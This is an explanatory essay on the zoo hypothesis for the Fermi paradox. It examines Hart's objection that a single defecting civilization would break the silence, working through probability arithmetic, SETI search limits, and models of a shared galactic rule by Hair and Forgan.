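# The zoo hypothesis and the single-defector objection

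## What the zoo hypothesis says and what it is meant to explain

The zoo hypothesis is the claim that extraterrestrial civilizations know of Earth and deliberately keep us unaware of them. The radio astronomer John Ball named it in *The Zoo Hypothesis* (1973), a paper in the journal *Icarus*. It is one of many attempts to explain why we have found no trace of other civilizations in a galaxy that looks old and large enough to hold many. The usual objection is that every civilization able to reach us would have to follow a rule against revealing themselves to us for as long as it could reach us. A single defector (a civilization, or part of one, that broke the rule where we would notice) would be enough to show us that extraterrestrials exist.

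### An old galaxy with nobody in sight

The Milky Way has been making stars for about ten billion years. The Sun is 4.6 billion years old, so many planets had a head start on ours of a billion years or more. Crossing the galaxy takes very little time by comparison. Its disc is about 100,000 light-years wide, and Kuiper and Morris (1977), in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Civilizations*, judged that nuclear fusion could drive a ship at a tenth of the speed of light, which would make the crossing take about a million years. Stops to settle and rebuild would lengthen that, perhaps by a lot, but a spread a hundred times slower would still take only one percent of the galaxy's age. Ball (1985), in *Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, estimated a shorter time. He gave humanity's own uncrewed probes "a few hundred-thousand years" to take over the galaxy, unless another civilization had already done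 so.

The physicist Enrico Fermi is supposed to have raised the puzzle over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, after the talk had turned to flying saucers. According to Universe Today's *Beyond "Fermi's Paradox" VIII*, he asked, "Where is everybody?" Michael Hart turned the question into an argument in 1975. He started from the observation that no beings from space are on Earth now, which he called Fact A, and concluded that there are none elsewhere in the galaxy. Fact A covers only visitors, while David Brin's broader term, the Great Silence, covers the absence of any sign, including signals and engineering works. The zoo hypothesis has to explain all of this, so it requires the zoo's keepers to hide their radio traffic and engineering as well as stay away from Earth.

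Kuiper and Morris argued from the time scales that the galaxy is either essentially empty of technological civilizations or extensively colonized. Hart chose the first option. Proponents of the zoo hypothesis choose the second and accept nearly all the premises that create the puzzle (life is common, much of it is older than us, and some of it can travel), but they deny that we would know about these civilizations.

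### Ball's paper of 1973

Ball started from premises that most people searching for extraterrestrial intelligence already shared: life arises wherever conditions allow, there are many such places, and we are unaware of "them". His colleagues usually also assumed that extraterrestrials want to talk to us, but Ball rejected this. *The Laboratory Hypothesis* (Felton, 2022) quotes a passage in which he wrote that the lack of interaction makes sense only if they are deliberately avoiding us and have "set aside" our part of space as a zoo.

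The most important step in the argument concerns timing. Ball held that hardly any civilizations would be near our level. Most life would be far behind us, and the rest would be where Earth might be in a few million years. *Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (Ball 2004), a later note with the same title as the 1985 paper, gives the calculation. If 10¹² stars formed over 10¹⁰ years, or about 100 a year, then about 10⁵ formed within a millennium of the Sun, which is one in ten million. If each star has about one suitable planet and civilizations develop at roughly our pace, only one civilization in ten million is within a thousand years of us. Ball's star count is on the high side (200 to 400 billion is more usual), but the fraction doesn't depend on it, because it is just a thousand years divided by ten billion. Equating a civilization's age with its star's age is crude, but chance differences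 in how long evolution takes would not cluster civilizations around our level, so if others exist, few would be near it.

It follows that the others, if they have kept on developing, are enormously more capable than we are. Costanza (1981) questioned that condition in *Where is everybody?*, among the letters that *American Scientist* printed in response to an article Ball had published there in 1980. He objected that continuous development needs an essentially unlimited supply of free energy, which may not exist. Everyone would then be stuck not far above our level, having long since closed their space programmes for wasting energy. Ball replied that the Sun radiates about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, of which Earth intercepts 1.7 × 10¹⁷, and that most of even this small share goes to waste. Ball's argument is stronger. The sunlight that falls on one planet is already thousands of times what humanity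 uses, and while Costanza might be right that fusion will never be worthwhile, a civilization with access to a whole star would not need fusion power.

Ball also briefly considered the possibility of many civilizations. By analogy with history on Earth, he expected those that fell behind in technology to eventually be destroyed, tamed or assimilated. He therefore thought we need consider only the most advanced, "because they will be, in some sense, in control of the universe". The 1973 version depends on the few most advanced civilizations rather than on agreement among many equals, and the wishes of the rest matter little.

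Ball compared the zoo to the wilderness areas that humans already set aside and the isolated peoples they leave alone. In a perfect reserve, Ball wrote, the animals would neither interact with their keepers nor know of them. Real reserves fall well short of this, since elephants, for example, can see the rangers' trucks. The analogy therefore makes it much more plausible that an advanced civilization would want to protect us than that it would, or could, do so without ever showing itself. Ball assumed that such a civilization does not want us to find it and has the technology to make sure we don't.

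Ball acknowledged that the hypothesis is "falsifiable, but not, in principle, confirmable by future observations". One unmistakable signal would refute it, but another century of silence would not favour it over Hart's empty galaxy, since both predict silence. Ball called his idea "pessimistic and psychologically unpleasant" and added that unpleasant hypotheses have often turned out to be correct.

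He also mentioned a darker variant, in which we live in an artificial laboratory and extraterrestrials are experimenting on us. He found it "morbid and grotesque", but he set it aside because nothing testable follows from it and because, if somebody is arranging what we observe, we cannot trust the observations that led us to the idea.

Explaining Science's *The Zoo Hypothesis* (2017) points out that the idea is decades older than its name. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of rocket theory, suggested in the early 1930s that older beings stay away because humanity is not yet ready for them. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker* (1937), the advanced worlds hide from younger ones so that the younger worlds keep their independence of mind.

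### Ten answers to Fermi's question

The 1980 article offered five possible answers to the question of where everybody is. By 1985 Ball had ten, arranged roughly by how much extraterrestrials know and care about us. The headings in the right-hand column come from his 2004 note, and SETI stands for the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

| | Answer | Ball's heading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody else exists, or humans are the most advanced so far | Popular views |
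| 2 | Others exist but are primitive and do not know of us | Popular views |
| 3 | Others are at about our level and might like to talk | SETI views |
| 4 | Others know of us and would talk if they could get our attention | SETI views |
| 5 | Others know of us and do not care | Unpopular view |
| 6 | A few of their scientists study us discreetly | Zoo hypothesis |
| 7 | They study us in some detail, but inconspicuously | Zoo hypothesis |
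| 8 | They study us and now and then meddle | Philosophy and religion |
| 9 | We are an experiment in their laboratory | Philosophy and religion |
| 10 | A supernatural god exists | Philosophy and religion |

Answers 6 and 7 are the zoo hypothesis, since in both somebody watches and nobody interferes. Ball considered answers 8 and 9, in which the watchers dabble or experiment, to be outside science, for the same reason he gave against the laboratory hypothesis in 1973. He added that calling a hypothesis unscientific is very different from calling it wrong.

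The zoo hypothesis is harder to distinguish from indifference. In answer 5, we pose no threat and own nothing that extraterrestrials want, so they go about their business and we are too primitive to notice. Ball thought this likely, and unpopular mainly because it is unflattering. Indifference requires no rule or compliance, because nobody is hiding. Hiding takes effort, so Ball reasoned that if they conceal themselves, they must care about us, "else why bother to hide?" But he also compared our relation to them with that of trilobites or mollusks to humans, and remarked that we are about as likely to join a galactic community as oysters are to join ours. That comparison suggests they would not go to much trouble to hide from us.

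He ended up leaning towards answer 6, comparing us to army ants, which the biologist E. O. Wilson knows and cares about but Bill Clinton does not. This is a rather limited version of the zoo hypothesis, in which a few specialists keep their distance from us and the rest of their civilization has never heard of us. It is more believable than a galaxy-wide decree, but it explains less, because those who have never heard of us are not trying to stay out of sight.

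Both the 1985 paper and the later note also allow for combinations, such as one civilization in category 7 and another in category 2. Ball thought a mixture of this kind was the most likely answer. In his example, the category 2 civilization is too primitive to reveal the zoo to us. The mixture would be much less stable if the second civilization were in category 4, where it knows of us and would like to talk. Ball would presumably have replied that category 4 is empty, because any civilization able to find us is also able to get our attention. He did argue that the popular views "vastly underestimate the abilities" of other civilizations.

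### Why anyone would keep away

Respect for independent development is the motive most people think of first, and it underlies the comparison with nature reserves. In a sentence that Ball quotes, Kuiper and Morris wrote that complete contact with a superior civilization, one that made its whole store of knowledge available to us, "would abort [our] further development". Ball argued that such a civilization would already know almost everything we might discover, so it would only have to teach us, and he did not care to be "a perpetual pupil".

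This reason can be selfish as well as kind. An old civilization that lacks novelty may one day get something new from a young culture that works things out for itself, but not from one that has copied the answers. This motive is more robust than benevolence because it does not require the others to be nice. It does require them to value what we might come up with, which is a lot to assume if, on Ball's time scale, we are as primitive to them as trilobites are to us.

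Ball accepted that contact often destroys the lesser culture, but argued that we are in little danger of it. Cultures have to be fairly close in age to exchange ideas, and in biology species wipe each other out when they compete directly for the same resources. A civilization millions of years ahead may be too remote from us for either to happen. If he is right, protecting our culture is a weaker reason for keeping us in a zoo.

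Other motives concern the watchers' own safety. J. T. Enright of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography, in a letter printed alongside Costanza's, proposed a "silence-is-golden" hypothesis. No civilization can be sure it is the most powerful, so each works out the risks and decides to keep quiet and listen. Enright offered this as a minor variant of Ball's view, but in his version every civilization keeps quiet for its own sake, without any rule about Earth and without necessarily knowing that Earth is there.

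On whether anyone would keep up a study for so long, Nielsen (2015) points out in *The Zoo Hypothesis as Thought Experiment* that ten thousand years of human civilization would be one percent of the life of a million-year-old one. One percent of our own history is a century, and humans already run scientific programmes that have lasted longer. Nielsen also warns against reading human motives into alien minds, which applies to every motive in this list. Any of them might explain why one civilization leaves us alone, but it is a separate and much larger claim that all civilizations would have such a motive.

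### Brin's "Great Silence"

Ten years after Ball's paper, David Brin, later better known as a novelist, reviewed the whole field in *The Great Silence* (1983). He began from the same conflict as Hart. If travel between stars is possible well below the speed of light, spacefaring species "or their machine surrogates" should pervade the galaxy, yet we see none. He thought both sides of the debate suffered from personal bias and a lack of detailed comparison. One camp was looking for optimistic excuses, while the other embraced the silence as proof that humanity has an open frontier to itself. Brin therefore set out to compare the explanations instead of defending a favourite.

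His framework was the Drake equation, the product of factors that estimates how many detectable civilizations exist at a given time. A lecturer's notes on the paper, *The 'Great Silence'*, give his version of it:

E = R × f_g × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

Here R is the rate at which the galaxy forms stars, f_g is the fraction of those stars that are stable and have planets, and n_e is the number of suitable planets in each such system. The next three factors are the fraction of those planets on which life arises, the fraction of planets with life on which intelligence evolves, and the fraction of intelligent species that develop detectable technology. L is how long a technological culture lasts.

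E counts only the places where a civilization arose on its own, and leaves out whether anyone travels or wants to meet us. Brin therefore added a second quantity, C, the chance of contact. It is a sum over all E home worlds, in which each world's term depends on how many neighbouring systems its species has settled (n_j) and on a factor for how readily that species and humanity would come into contact (A_j). The number of settled systems depends on the speed of expansion and on how long a colony survives (L′). If colonies last, the settled region is a full sphere and the number of settled systems grows as the cube of its radius. If they die out quickly, only the outer shell is inhabited and the number grows as the square. When the shell reaches the edges of the galactic disc, it becomes a ring that spreads and burns out like a grass fire.

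Brin looked for the factor that keeps C so low and found no obvious candidate among the early ones. Self-destruction explains little unless it is nearly universal, because even one survivor in a hundred would settle into a long maturity and come to dominate. Slow travel also explains little, because a species moving at under a tenth of the speed of light, in hops of less than five parsecs (about 16 light-years), could populate the galaxy in some 60 million years. That leaves short-lived colonies or a very small A.

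Brin listed quarantine under A, along with civilizations that stay quiet out of caution, searches that listen in the wrong way, species that have lost interest in spaceflight, and space-dwellers who might cherish living planets as nurseries. Quarantine could mean that a benevolent species is waiting for us to mature, that others consider us dangerous, or that they are already in secret contact with some of us. Because C is a sum, none of these explanations works if it applies to only one species. A has to be close to zero in every term that matters, and one widespread, talkative species is enough to keep C from being small.

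Brin's principle of non-exclusiveness was to expect diversity unless some mechanism enforces conformity. In his conclusion, which Science Frontiers' *The 'great silence'* (1984) reprinted at length, he named only two hypotheses that seemed to him wholly consistent with that principle and with observation, and the zoo hypothesis was not one of them. One was "Deadly Probes", in which a rare hostile species has sent out machines that destroy newcomers soon after they discover radio. The other was "Ecological Holocaust", in which waves of settlers strip planets of their native life and then die out.

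Yet he closed with a very similar idea. He did not believe that older species must be wiser than we are, but one wise species might have arisen early, lived long, and taught later species to respect the hidden potential of life. The silence might then be that of a nursery, "wherein adults speak softly" to avoid disturbing a dreaming child. This requires every later species to have learned the lesson. Almost thirty years later, Brin (2012) was blunter in *Solutions to Fermi Paradox Contest*. Replying to a reader who suggested a *Star Trek*-style ban on interference, he wrote that the zoo comes in dozens of variations, and that all of them assume the aliens either are few and share the same values "or else have one heckuva police force".

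## The single-defector objection, premise by premise

### Hart's Vegans

Two years after Ball named the zoo hypothesis, Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, rejected it along with every other explanation of its type. He sorted the explanations of Fact A into four groups: travel between the stars is infeasible, extraterrestrials have chosen not to come, they have not had time to arrive, or they came and did not stay. He called the second group sociological and included in it the zoo hypothesis, the idea that advanced civilizations prefer spiritual contemplation to exploration, and the idea that they blow themselves up soon after discovering atomic energy.

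Hart gave the example that a preference for contemplation might explain why the inhabitants of Vega III did not visit Earth in 600,000 BC. But cultures change, and the Vegans of 599,000 BC, or of any later millennium, could care less about spiritual matters and more about space travel. Even if the Vegans never change, their temperament can't explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. Such an explanation is therefore sufficient only if it applies to "every race in the Galaxy, and at every time". Hart noted that even a mechanism effective 90 percent of the time would not be enough.

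He then worked out whether others have had time to reach us. Suppose a species sends expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony later does the same. At a tenth of the speed of light, with no pauses, the frontier would pass through most of the galaxy in 650,000 years. Pauses as long as the voyages would roughly double that. Anyone who set out more than two million years ago has therefore had time to get here, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the first travellers in a galaxy ten billion years old had set out later than that. They would also be unlikely to miss the Sun, because if one neighbouring colony ignored it, an expedition from another would arrive within a few thousand years.

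The astronomer Ian Crawford (2000) gave Hart's argument a wide audience in *Scientific American*, writing that an advanced civilization "should by rights already be on our doorstep". In *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014) called the mistake Hart had identified the "monocultural fallacy", which is assuming that a solution plausible for one culture of one species applies to all cultures of all species. In *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony*, Forgan (2011) classed the zoo hypothesis as a "soft" solution for the same reason, since one civilization can undo it by breaking the treaty.

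Hart moved rather quickly from the contemplation hypothesis to the zoo hypothesis, though. A zoo is closer to a law than to a taste for contemplation, so others may still enforce it on Vegans who no longer respect it. Hart included "political explanations" in his sociological group but never discussed enforcement.

Applied to the zoo hypothesis, his argument needs five premises:

1. The galaxy has held many civilizations.
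2. They decide independently whether to leave us alone.
3. Each of them could reach us or signal to us.
4. We would notice if one of them did.
5. The rule has to hold for as long as anyone could break it.

If all five premises are true, the silence is very hard to explain. A defender of the zoo hypothesis has to reject at least one, and rejecting the premise that there are many civilizations is a major concession. Wright and colleagues remark that rescuing a sociological explanation by supposing that spacefaring species have arisen only a few times amounts to agreeing with Hart that they are rare. The position is still coherent, and fairly close to Ball's own, since he thought only the few most advanced civilizations counted.

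### The arithmetic

Suppose there are N civilizations, and each has probability p of defecting at some point while it can reach us. If they choose independently, the probability that none defects is (1 − p)^N. Even if p is only one in a thousand, this probability is about 0.37 for 1,000 civilizations and 0.000045 for 10,000.

N has to include every civilization that has ever had the chance to defect, which may be far more than exist now. Crawford (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches*, gives an optimistic case in which one technological civilization arises in the galaxy every year and each lasts a thousand years. Only about a thousand would exist at any moment, the nearest probably several thousand light-years away, but about ten billion would already have died out.

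Hart's Vegans also show that a civilization chooses repeatedly, so it is more natural to give each civilization a rate of defection and multiply by the time available. A hundred civilizations, each lasting a billion years, add up to 100 billion civilization-years. For an even chance that none defects, the expected number of defections over that period has to stay below 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2). That allows fewer than about seven defections per million civilizations per million years. A civilization would have to keep the rule for an average of 144 billion years, about ten times the age of the universe.

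If some civilizations are more tempted to break the silence than others, the chance that all stay silent is lower than it would be if each had the average p, because the most talkative ones reduce it the most. Differences within a civilization matter too. According to the review *SETI in 2022* (2024), Lindsey argued that hypotheses about extraterrestrials often treat each civilization as a "unified rational actor", an assumption that political scientists had already criticised when applied to states. If a faction or a single ship can break the rule, the number of independent choosers is much larger than the number of civilizations.

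All of this assumes independence. Suppose instead that with probability q there is some common cause that keeps everyone silent, such as a shared rule or an effective police force, and that otherwise they choose independently as before. The probability of silence becomes q + (1 − q)(1 − p)^N. With p = 0.001, it works out as follows:

| Number of civilizations | Probability of silence, independent choices | Probability of silence, q = 0.1 |
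|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 10,000 | 0.000045 | 0.10 |

For large N the second term vanishes, and the result depends almost entirely on q. Someone who started with even odds between an empty galaxy and one with 10,000 civilizations, and set q at 0.1, would end up giving the crowded galaxy about a one in eleven chance. That is a substantial drop, but the independent model makes the crowded galaxy nearly impossible. Hart's argument is only as strong as the case for a small q, and he offered little support for a small q beyond the variety of biology and culture.

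Our own ignorance has a similar effect. Suppose we think p is the same for every civilization, and is equally likely to be one in a thousand or one in a million. Using the average value of p would give 10,000 civilizations less than a one percent chance of all staying silent. The correct calculation averages the chance of silence under each value, which gives about 50 percent. So anyone who takes seriously the possibility that advanced civilizations are all very reluctant to interfere can't become nearly certain that one would break the silence just by multiplying probabilities across many civilizations.

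A common cause can affect every civilization without any agreement among them. In 1983, Robert Freitas objected to the assumption that "one bad apple spoils the lot". He suggested that there may be no bad apples, because civilizations that would spoil the rest destroy themselves first, and the distances between stars keep them isolated until then. On this view, the traits that would make a civilization overrun the galaxy also kill it early, which lowers p for every civilization.

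Freitas's filter is a reasonable answer to Hart's settlers, but it works much less well for the zoo. The defector in a zoo might just be friendly rather than greedy or reckless, and it's hard to see why civilizations that send greetings should tend to destroy themselves. The filter would also have to work nearly without exception, and Hart found nuclear war implausible as an explanation for the same reason. If the filter did work that well, there would be less need for a zoo, because the civilizations most likely to have disturbed us would be dead.

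### What we would have noticed

"Defection" covers both settling Earth, which would have left a permanent mark, and sending a radio message, which leaves no trace once it has passed.

| Breach | What it would leave behind | When we could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Settling Earth | A disrupted history of life | Over most of Earth's history |
| Settling elsewhere in the solar system | Ruins, mines, debris | At any date, but only where we have looked |
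| Visiting | Perhaps a probe, perhaps nothing | At any date, if something survives and we have looked there |
| Sending a signal | Nothing | Since 1960, with a telescope listening in the right way |

The strongest evidence is against the settlement of Earth. Crawford argues that if anyone had taken over the planet for their own purposes, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact. In his popular article *Xenology*, Brin pointed out that even brief visitors to the early Earth could have changed the whole course of life here by being careless with their garbage or latrine. But a zoo's keepers would presumably take care to avoid this.

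The evidence from the rest of the solar system is less clear. Wright and colleagues find it hard to imagine how we could miss the remains of a colony here, even an extinct one. That may be right for a large colony, but we could more easily have missed something smaller. Freitas calculated in 1983 that 99.95 percent of the solar system's surface area outside Earth had not been examined finely enough to spot an object one to ten metres across. Orbiters have since photographed the Moon and Mars in far more detail, but those two make up only about 0.2 percent of the area he counted. Hart accepted that there might have been past visitors, but replied that every one of them would still have had to choose not to stay. That is evidence against a galaxy full of would-be settlers, but it does not show that nobody has ever broken a rule against visiting.

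*Undetected past contacts with technological species* (2026) counts more than 200 searches for signals since 1960, without a confirmed detection. Margot (2026) describes one of the most thorough, which he led, in *Results of ten years of UCLA SETI searches*. His group used the 100-metre Green Bank Telescope to capture emissions from more than 70,000 stars, and traced all of the roughly 100 million candidate signals to human technology. The search could have detected a transmitter like Arecibo's planetary radar, the most powerful on Earth until the telescope collapsed, from 415 light-years away. Margot also concludes with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 6.3 in 100,000 stars within 20,000 light-years have a much stronger transmitter, of at least 5 × 10¹⁶ watts (counted as if it radiated equally in all directions).

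That limit is strict by the standards of the field, but it still allows some 630,000 such transmitters for every ten billion stars, so it is far too loose to rule out a single defector. It also assumes that the transmitters always point at us. If they do so only one percent of the time, the limit is a hundred times weaker.

Margot's search covered narrowband signals between 1.15 and 1.73 gigahertz. *A Wideband Technosignature Search of 210,191 Nearby Main-sequence Stars* (2026) notes that human transmitters increasingly spread their power over wide bands, which makes them effectively invisible to searches for very narrow signals. Coverage can also be measured as a share of the "cosmic haystack", an imaginary space of all the places, frequencies, strengths and other properties a signal might have. *A Large-Scale Technosignature Survey of the Anti-Solar Point* (2026), which describes a search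 with the Allen Telescope Array in California, estimates that the full survey will cover between 5 × 10⁻²¹ and 3 × 10⁻²⁰ of that space.

These fractions somewhat overstate our ignorance, because a defector who wanted us to notice would choose a signal that was easy to find. Margot thinks a search is most likely to succeed if others have built easily recognisable beacons, and a keeper already stationed near Earth could easily get our attention. But the message would still have to arrive while we were listening. A hundred civilizations over the 66 years since 1960 amount to only 6,600 civilization-years. If defections were brief messages, each civilization could send one about every 9,500 years and there would still be an even chance that none had arrived in that time, even if we caught every message that did. The corresponding figure for settlement over a billion years was 144 billion years.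 For the same even chance, settlement would therefore have to be about 15 million times rarer than brief messages, although long-running beacons would narrow the gap.

The civilizations maintaining a zoo might also reveal themselves by accident. Crawford draws on Alexey Arkhipov's suggestion from the 1990s that any spacefaring civilization produces large amounts of debris, and that starlight pushes the smallest specks, perhaps a thousandth of a millimetre across, into interstellar space. Even civilizations that quarantine Earth may be unable to stop these particles from drifting in. Crawford proposes looking for them in lunar soil. A speck of unmistakably artificial alloy would show that other civilizations had existed, even if all of them had obeyed the rule against contact.

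### How long the rule must hold, and how widely

If the keepers care only about technological species, they may have had to hide only since we became one. They would then have had to keep the rule for a few thousand years, or even a few hundred, instead of billions. *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (Centauri Dreams, 2024) draws this defence from the work of the physicist Amri Wandel.

*The Fermi Paradox revisited* (Wandel, 2022) assumes, without proposing a rule of concealment, that civilizations do not bother to explore planets that merely have life, because such planets are common and probes are expensive. Technology would attract them, but our radio signals have travelled less than 100 light-years. A probe moving at a fifth of the speed of light could already be here in response to those signals only if it came from within about 16 light-years. Wandel calls the age at which a civilization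 can expect a first reply its Contact Era. If the galaxy has between 10,000 and a million civilizations, this era begins 400 to 2,000 years after the first radio transmissions. For probes at a tenth of the speed of light, his formula gives roughly 2,000 to 11,000 years.

This explains well why nobody has answered us, but it does little to explain why nobody was here already. Earth has had life for billions of years, and as Crawford stresses, that life was observable from afar the whole time. Wandel compares living planets to asteroids, since we would not send a mission to every one. The comparison suits a civilization that has to supply every probe from its home world, but in Hart's scheme each colony explores only its own neighbours. Wandel therefore needs every civilization, and every colony, to pass over living planets for billions of years, which is the kind of universal claim Hart objected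 to. The claim may be more believable if they are indifferent than if they are obeying a rule, but then they don't know about Earth in particular, so the explanation is no longer a zoo hypothesis.

The rule must also cover a lot of space. Centauri Dreams recalls Brin's point that the galaxy does not rotate like a solid disc, so the stars near the Sun keep changing, and so does the civilization closest to us. Nearby stars typically drift past one another at tens of kilometres per second, and at 30 kilometres per second a star covers 100 light-years in a million years. Hart's hundred nearest stars would therefore mostly be replaced within a few hundred thousand years. The Sun has also gone around the galaxy about twenty times since it formed. A treaty that held only in one region would have stopped covering us long ago, unless its guardians travelled with us.

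Rotation also makes it harder to argue that settlers have been slow. Some authors have proposed that a species might take two billion years to populate the galaxy. According to the lecturer's notes on Brin's paper, the mixing of stars reduces that to 500 million years.

### Defectors from other galaxies

Hart confined his argument to the Milky Way. The physicist Frank Tipler extended it in 1980 with self-replicating probes, uncrewed spacecraft that build copies of themselves from material they find and send the copies onward. According to the Hart-Tipler conjecture, if such probes could cross the galaxy quickly and none have arrived, nobody in the galaxy ever launched any. In *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026) asks what happens if the probes can also travel between galaxies.

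His model has three parameters: the rate λ at which each galaxy gives rise to an "infection", the speed u at which it spreads, and the date at which the first one can start. An infection is anything that spreads by itself and leaves a region without observers like us. The filled fraction of the universe is f = 1 − e^(−X), where X is the expected number of infections that have reached a given galaxy. In a universe that did not expand, X would be

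X = λT + (π/3) n λ u³ T⁴

where T is the time since infections became possible and n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume. The first term covers infections that start at home and the second those that arrive from outside. The second grows so steeply because the volume within reach increases as the cube of time, while new infections keep appearing inside it. Kipping then adds the expansion of the universe, which slows the spread, and solves the equations numerically.

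Assuming infections could start 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and spread at a tenth of the speed of light, they would fill half the universe by now if about one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. This is equivalent to exposing each galaxy to the defectors of roughly 700,000 others. At close to the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion would be enough. Kipping told Universe Today that the result surprised him, as he had expected cosmic expansion to cut most galaxies off from one another.

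So the work does add possible defectors, in principle a great many. A rule that everyone in the Milky Way obeys does not bind arrivals from elsewhere, and the keepers would have to turn those away too. But Kipping's infections are extreme defectors that spread without limit and keep working across intergalactic distances. A civilization in another galaxy that only wanted to talk to us would not count as one. His numbers therefore strengthen the case against unchecked expansion much more than the case against a quiet zoo with some unreliable members.

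Kipping also discusses a selection effect. Nobody like us could arise in a filled region, so we were bound to find ourselves in an unfilled one, however rare such regions are. If we reason as though we were picked at random from the observers who exist, we can learn almost nothing from our survival about how much of the universe is filled. If we instead give more weight to hypotheses with more observers, the favoured filled fraction is about 63 percent, where civilizations arise often but still have room. Kipping does not claim to know which way of reasoning is right.

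The same difficulty affects Hart's Fact A. If settlers had taken over Earth a billion years ago, we would not be here, so we could hardly have observed the breach with the clearest record. How much this weakens Hart's argument depends on which of those two ways of reasoning one accepts. Visits and signals largely avoid the problem, since most of them would have left us alive to notice, but we have searched for them least.

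## Whether civilizations could come to share one rule

Hart's argument multiplies the chance of defection across civilizations, which is valid only if each one decides independently. A young civilization that heard from older ones as it developed might instead adopt their customs. If every newcomer learned to leave planets like ours alone, the restraint of ten thousand civilizations might come from a single decision.

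### Clubs and interdicts

The usual name for such a community, the Galactic Club, comes from Ronald Bracewell's short book *The Galactic Club* (1975), which Stanford's alumni association first published in 1974. According to daviddarling.info's *Galactic Club*, Bracewell, a radio astronomer, meant a galaxy-wide community of advanced technological races, which may already be watching our progress. Our admission might depend on solving our environmental and political problems and becoming competent at interstellar communication or travel.

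*Interstellar Probes* (Freitas, 1980) describes Bracewell's club as sending out messenger probes to find new members. The club becomes a zoo only if its members also agree not to approach a candidate before it is ready. In David Schwartzman's later version, which Centauri Dreams' *To Join the ‘Galactic Club’* (2010) discusses, the club keeps us in quarantine because it considers us too primitive. It has surveillance stations throughout the galactic disc, built without faster-than-light travel.

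Members of a club of civilizations gain access to what the others know, and they could lose that access by breaking its rules. This is a stronger reason to comply than goodwill, but it doesn't apply to a civilization that doesn't want to belong. Harrison, a psychologist who wrote about contact with extraterrestrials, defined the club as the largest network of communicating civilizations in the galaxy, which need not include every civilization.

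Martyn Fogg made the agreement explicit in his interdict hypothesis of 1987. He supposed that civilizations filled the galaxy long ago and settled into a stable order in which they value new knowledge more than another planet. They leave living worlds alone because evolution there produces information they cannot get elsewhere. In *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, Forgan (2016) summarises the ban as being for their sake as well as ours. But this information probably has diminishing returns, so the hypothesis explains why the members would spare some living planets better than why they would spare all of them.

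Neither proposal explains how civilizations that evolved separately, thousands of light-years apart, would arrive at the same agreement.

### Hair's long lead

Hair (2011), in *Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence*, suggested that civilizations might all follow the rule set by the first one. He drew each civilization's arrival date from a normal distribution (a bell curve) and measured the time between the first and second arrivals, averaged over 100 runs for each setting. In the smallest population he tried, the first civilization was alone for an average of 513.9 million years. With 10,000 civilizations, it was still alone for 309.9 million years, or 158.6 million with the narrowest spread of arrival dates.

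The lead is so long because the first civilization is an outlier in the thin early tail of the curve. For a large number N of civilizations and a standard deviation σ, the expected lead is roughly σ/√(2 ln N). Hair used standard deviations from 650 million to 1.5 billion years, which give leads of about 150 million to 350 million years with 10,000 civilizations. Even increasing the number of civilizations from 10,000 to a million would shorten the lead by less than a fifth.

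Hair thought that with that much time, the first civilization could be there when each of the others began and steer them towards a common culture. A rule against contacting young species could then spread because the oldest civilization happened to favour it, without the others having to invent it independently.

The length of the first civilization's lead depends heavily on the bell curve. If 10,000 civilizations arose at an even rate over ten billion years, the average gap would be only a million years, though that is still ten times as long as light needs to cross the galaxy. Forgan defends the curve by arguing that many independent factors determine when a civilization appears, and that sums of many such factors tend towards a normal distribution. This argument is good for the middle of the curve but much weaker for the extreme tail, where the first civilization sits.

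The more serious gap is that Hair's model accounts for when civilizations arise but not where. A long lead over the second civilization doesn't guarantee that every later civilization will hear from an older one in time, especially if the first has died out by then.

### Forgan's chain of culture

Forgan added the places in his 2011 paper. He assumed that no single civilization lives long enough to teach all the others, so each has to hand the rule on to the next in a "chain of culture". For each pair of successive civilizations, he calculated

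H = c²t² − r²

where t is the time between their arrivals, r is the distance between their home worlds and c is the speed of light. A civilization "arrives" when it builds its first radio telescope or something equivalent. If H is positive, the older civilization's signals get there before the younger one can receive them, so the younger one grows up under its influence. If H is negative, the newcomer starts out on its own and the chain breaks.

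Take two civilizations 32,600 light-years apart, which is 10 kiloparsecs in the unit Forgan uses.

| Time between arrivals | H (square kiloparsecs) | When the older civilization's first signal arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 years | −62 | 12,600 years after the younger one can listen |
| 1,000,000 years | +93,900 | 967,400 years before the younger one can listen |

Forgan first ran a simple model 10,000 times for each of five settings, with between 100 and 10,000 civilizations placed at random in a ring about as far from the galactic centre as the Sun. H kept changing sign and averaged close to zero. He then simulated 30 galaxies more realistically under each of two assumptions about how easily complex life develops. In the sparse galaxies, the chain broke at least once in every run, and in the crowded ones, H was negative almost throughout. He concluded that hegemony, in which one civilization's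 rule holds over all later ones, would normally fail.

However, his reported values of H for the simulated galaxies are inconsistent with signals travelling at the speed of light. In the crowded galaxy he plots, the longest gap between arrivals is about a million years, and he finds essentially no case of H well above zero. As the table shows, a gap that long should give an H of roughly 94,000. For the sparse galaxies, he equates an H of about 2,000 with some 50 million years of advance signalling. But the square root of H gives a distance of 45 kiloparsecs, which light covers in about 146,000 years. Both results would make sense if the calculation had signals moving at one kiloparsec per million years, roughly 300 times slower than light. If so, the calculation counts the chain as broken far too often.

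A recalculation of the simple model puts two random points on the ring about 33,000 light-years apart on average. With 10,000 civilizations and Hair's widest spread of dates, about 6 percent of the links fail, or around 600 breaks. With 1,000 civilizations there are about six breaks, and with 100 there are usually none. So Forgan's conclusion holds for a crowded galaxy, where newcomers often arrive before their predecessor's signals can reach them, but not for a sparse one. A sparse galaxy has a different problem, because each civilization has to survive long enough to greet its successor, and with 100 civilizations the average gap is about 76 million years.

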